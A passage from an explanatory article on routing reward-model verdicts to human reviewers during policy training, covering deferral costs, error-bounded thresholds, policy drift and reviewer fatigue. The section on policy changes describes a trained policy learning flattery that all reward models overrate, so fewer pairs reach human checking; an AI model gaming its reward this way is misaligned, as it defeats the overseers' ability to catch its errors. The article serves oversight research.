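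The gain is about 30 more correct verdicts for roughly 1,500 ratings. Raters completed 25 ratings an hour, so each sentence took about 13 minutes. Under the deferral rule, the ratings are justified only if avoiding a wrong verdict is worth more than about two hours of a rater's time. The true gain may be a little smaller, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

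Showing raters search results and quotations from sources raised their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. In a larger follow-up, majority verdicts from raters with this help brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, though some of those raters had practised in earlier rounds. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict did not significantly raise accuracy overall. It helped when the model was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when the model was wrong.

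When contested pairs go to reviewers, someone has to decide whether to show them the committee's scores. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), which proposes sending a case to human arbitrators when AI agents disagree, suggests that confidence and patterns of disagreement may be more useful to arbitrators than the agents' reasoning. But in experiments by Jain and colleagues, showing raters the model's verdict with its confidence made them rely on the model too much. It seems safer to show reviewers the evidence and hide the scores until they have decided.

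*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the deferral rule to include the cost of collecting evidence. The extended rule chooses the combination of expert and advice that minimizes the expected loss from mistakes plus fees. A reviewer who isn't worth asking without evidence may be worth asking when given a good set of sources.

### Setting the threshold

Labelling some pairs and choosing the lowest confidence threshold with an acceptable observed error rate is risky, because that rate may be low by luck, and searching through many thresholds makes this more likely. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead uses an upper limit on the error rate. The method starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step, stopping before the upper limit exceeds the target.

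Suppose the developer wants an error rate of at most 10 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. If the model accepts 200 of the labelled pairs at some threshold and gets 12 wrong, the observed rate is 6 per cent and the upper limit is about 9 per cent, so the developer can loosen the threshold further. If it gets 16 wrong, the observed rate is 8 per cent but the upper limit is about 11 per cent, which is too high.

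Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries with 500 labelled pairs and 1,000 random splits of the data. Each pair went first to a small model, then to a larger one if the first was not confident enough, and then to GPT-4-turbo if the second wasn't either. The method met the 90 per cent target in 90.8 per cent of splits. A threshold for GPT-4-turbo based on the observed error rate met it in only 47.5 per cent, and trusting the model whenever it was at least 90 per cent confident met it in 42.0 per cent. But the method left 44 per cent of the pairs without a verdict, and a system with human reviewers would send all of those to people.

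*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts more verdicts by using a weaker guarantee. It limits the average error rate over many repetitions, so the rate for any particular threshold may be higher. For a 10 per cent limit, the number of errors plus one must be at most 10 per cent of the labelled pairs that the model accepts. A threshold that accepts 100 pairs can have up to 9 errors, and one that accepts 500 can have up to 49. In tests with this limit, the error rate averaged between 9.7 and 9.9 per cent.

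Both methods need a random sample of labelled pairs, including pairs on which all the models agree. The limit therefore also covers errors that the models share, which a rule based only on disagreement would miss. It doesn't cover errors that the labellers share with the models.

### When the policy changes

These guarantees hold only if new pairs resemble the labelled ones, and training a policy changes the pairs. In an invented example, a committee is wrong on 4 per cent of ordinary agreed pairs and on 60 per cent of agreed pairs with a flattering answer. When the developer sets the threshold, 2 per cent of agreed pairs have a flattering answer, so the error rate across all agreed pairs is 5.1 per cent. Later in training, that share reaches 20 per cent and the error rate rises to 15.2 per cent. The threshold hasn't changed, and the router still accepts all these pairs.

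The workload can also change. If the policy starts to write unfamiliar answers, a distance-based router will send more pairs to the judge. If the policy learns to write flattery that every reward model overrates, a disagreement-based router will send fewer. A falling workload is therefore not a good reason to reduce checking.

The developer can send a fixed number of the most contested pairs from each batch, which keeps the workload steady but puts no limit on errors among the rest. They can also periodically label a new random sample of accepted pairs and set the threshold again. Labeling 500 pairs at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, so this is practical every few thousand training steps but not after every step.

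### Reviewers who tire or make mistakes

The deferral rule also depends on the judge's error rate, which for people varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy scans in the early morning but 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple images dropped by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

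Suppose a reviewer's error rate on the unfamiliar factual question in the first example rises from 10 to 25 per cent by late morning. The expected saving falls from £1.50 to £0.75, so the question is no longer worth sending at £1. Mou and colleagues account for this by giving the router a record of whether the reviewer's recent verdicts were right. The record covers only cases the router sent, and somebody has to find out the right answers later.

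Reviewers may become less accurate as they handle more cases. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines with each case. Their router counts the cases it has sent and learns to reserve the reviewer for cases where a person helps most. It also has upper and lower limits on the reviewer's share of the work. Exceeding the upper limit during training raises the penalty for deferring, which has the same effect as a higher c in the deferral rule. Both this router and that of Mou and colleagues outperformed methods that assume a reviewer's accuracy is constant, but both sets of experiments used simulated reviewers.

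Reviewers are also less accurate on difficult cases. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters were only 71.3 per cent accurate on the doubtful sentences. If the person in the comparison of three responses were equally accurate on contested pairs, deferral would give 85.1 per cent accuracy in the first case, still 5 points better than voting. With independent errors, deferral would give 85.4 per cent, 4 points worse than voting, and would require a human judgement on almost half of the pairs.

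Developers should measure reviewers' accuracy on contested pairs rather than ordinary ones. This is hard when the only available standard is other people's labels. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, comparing a language-model judge with their pooled label often makes the judge seem to match or surpass people. A developer who relied on that comparison might replace human reviewers with the judge on the pairs where the pooled label is least reliable.

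Raters can improve with practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters later, individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences. A developer who keeps the same reviewers for months should therefore repeat the measurements, because the best threshold and the most useful kind of help may change as the reviewers improve.
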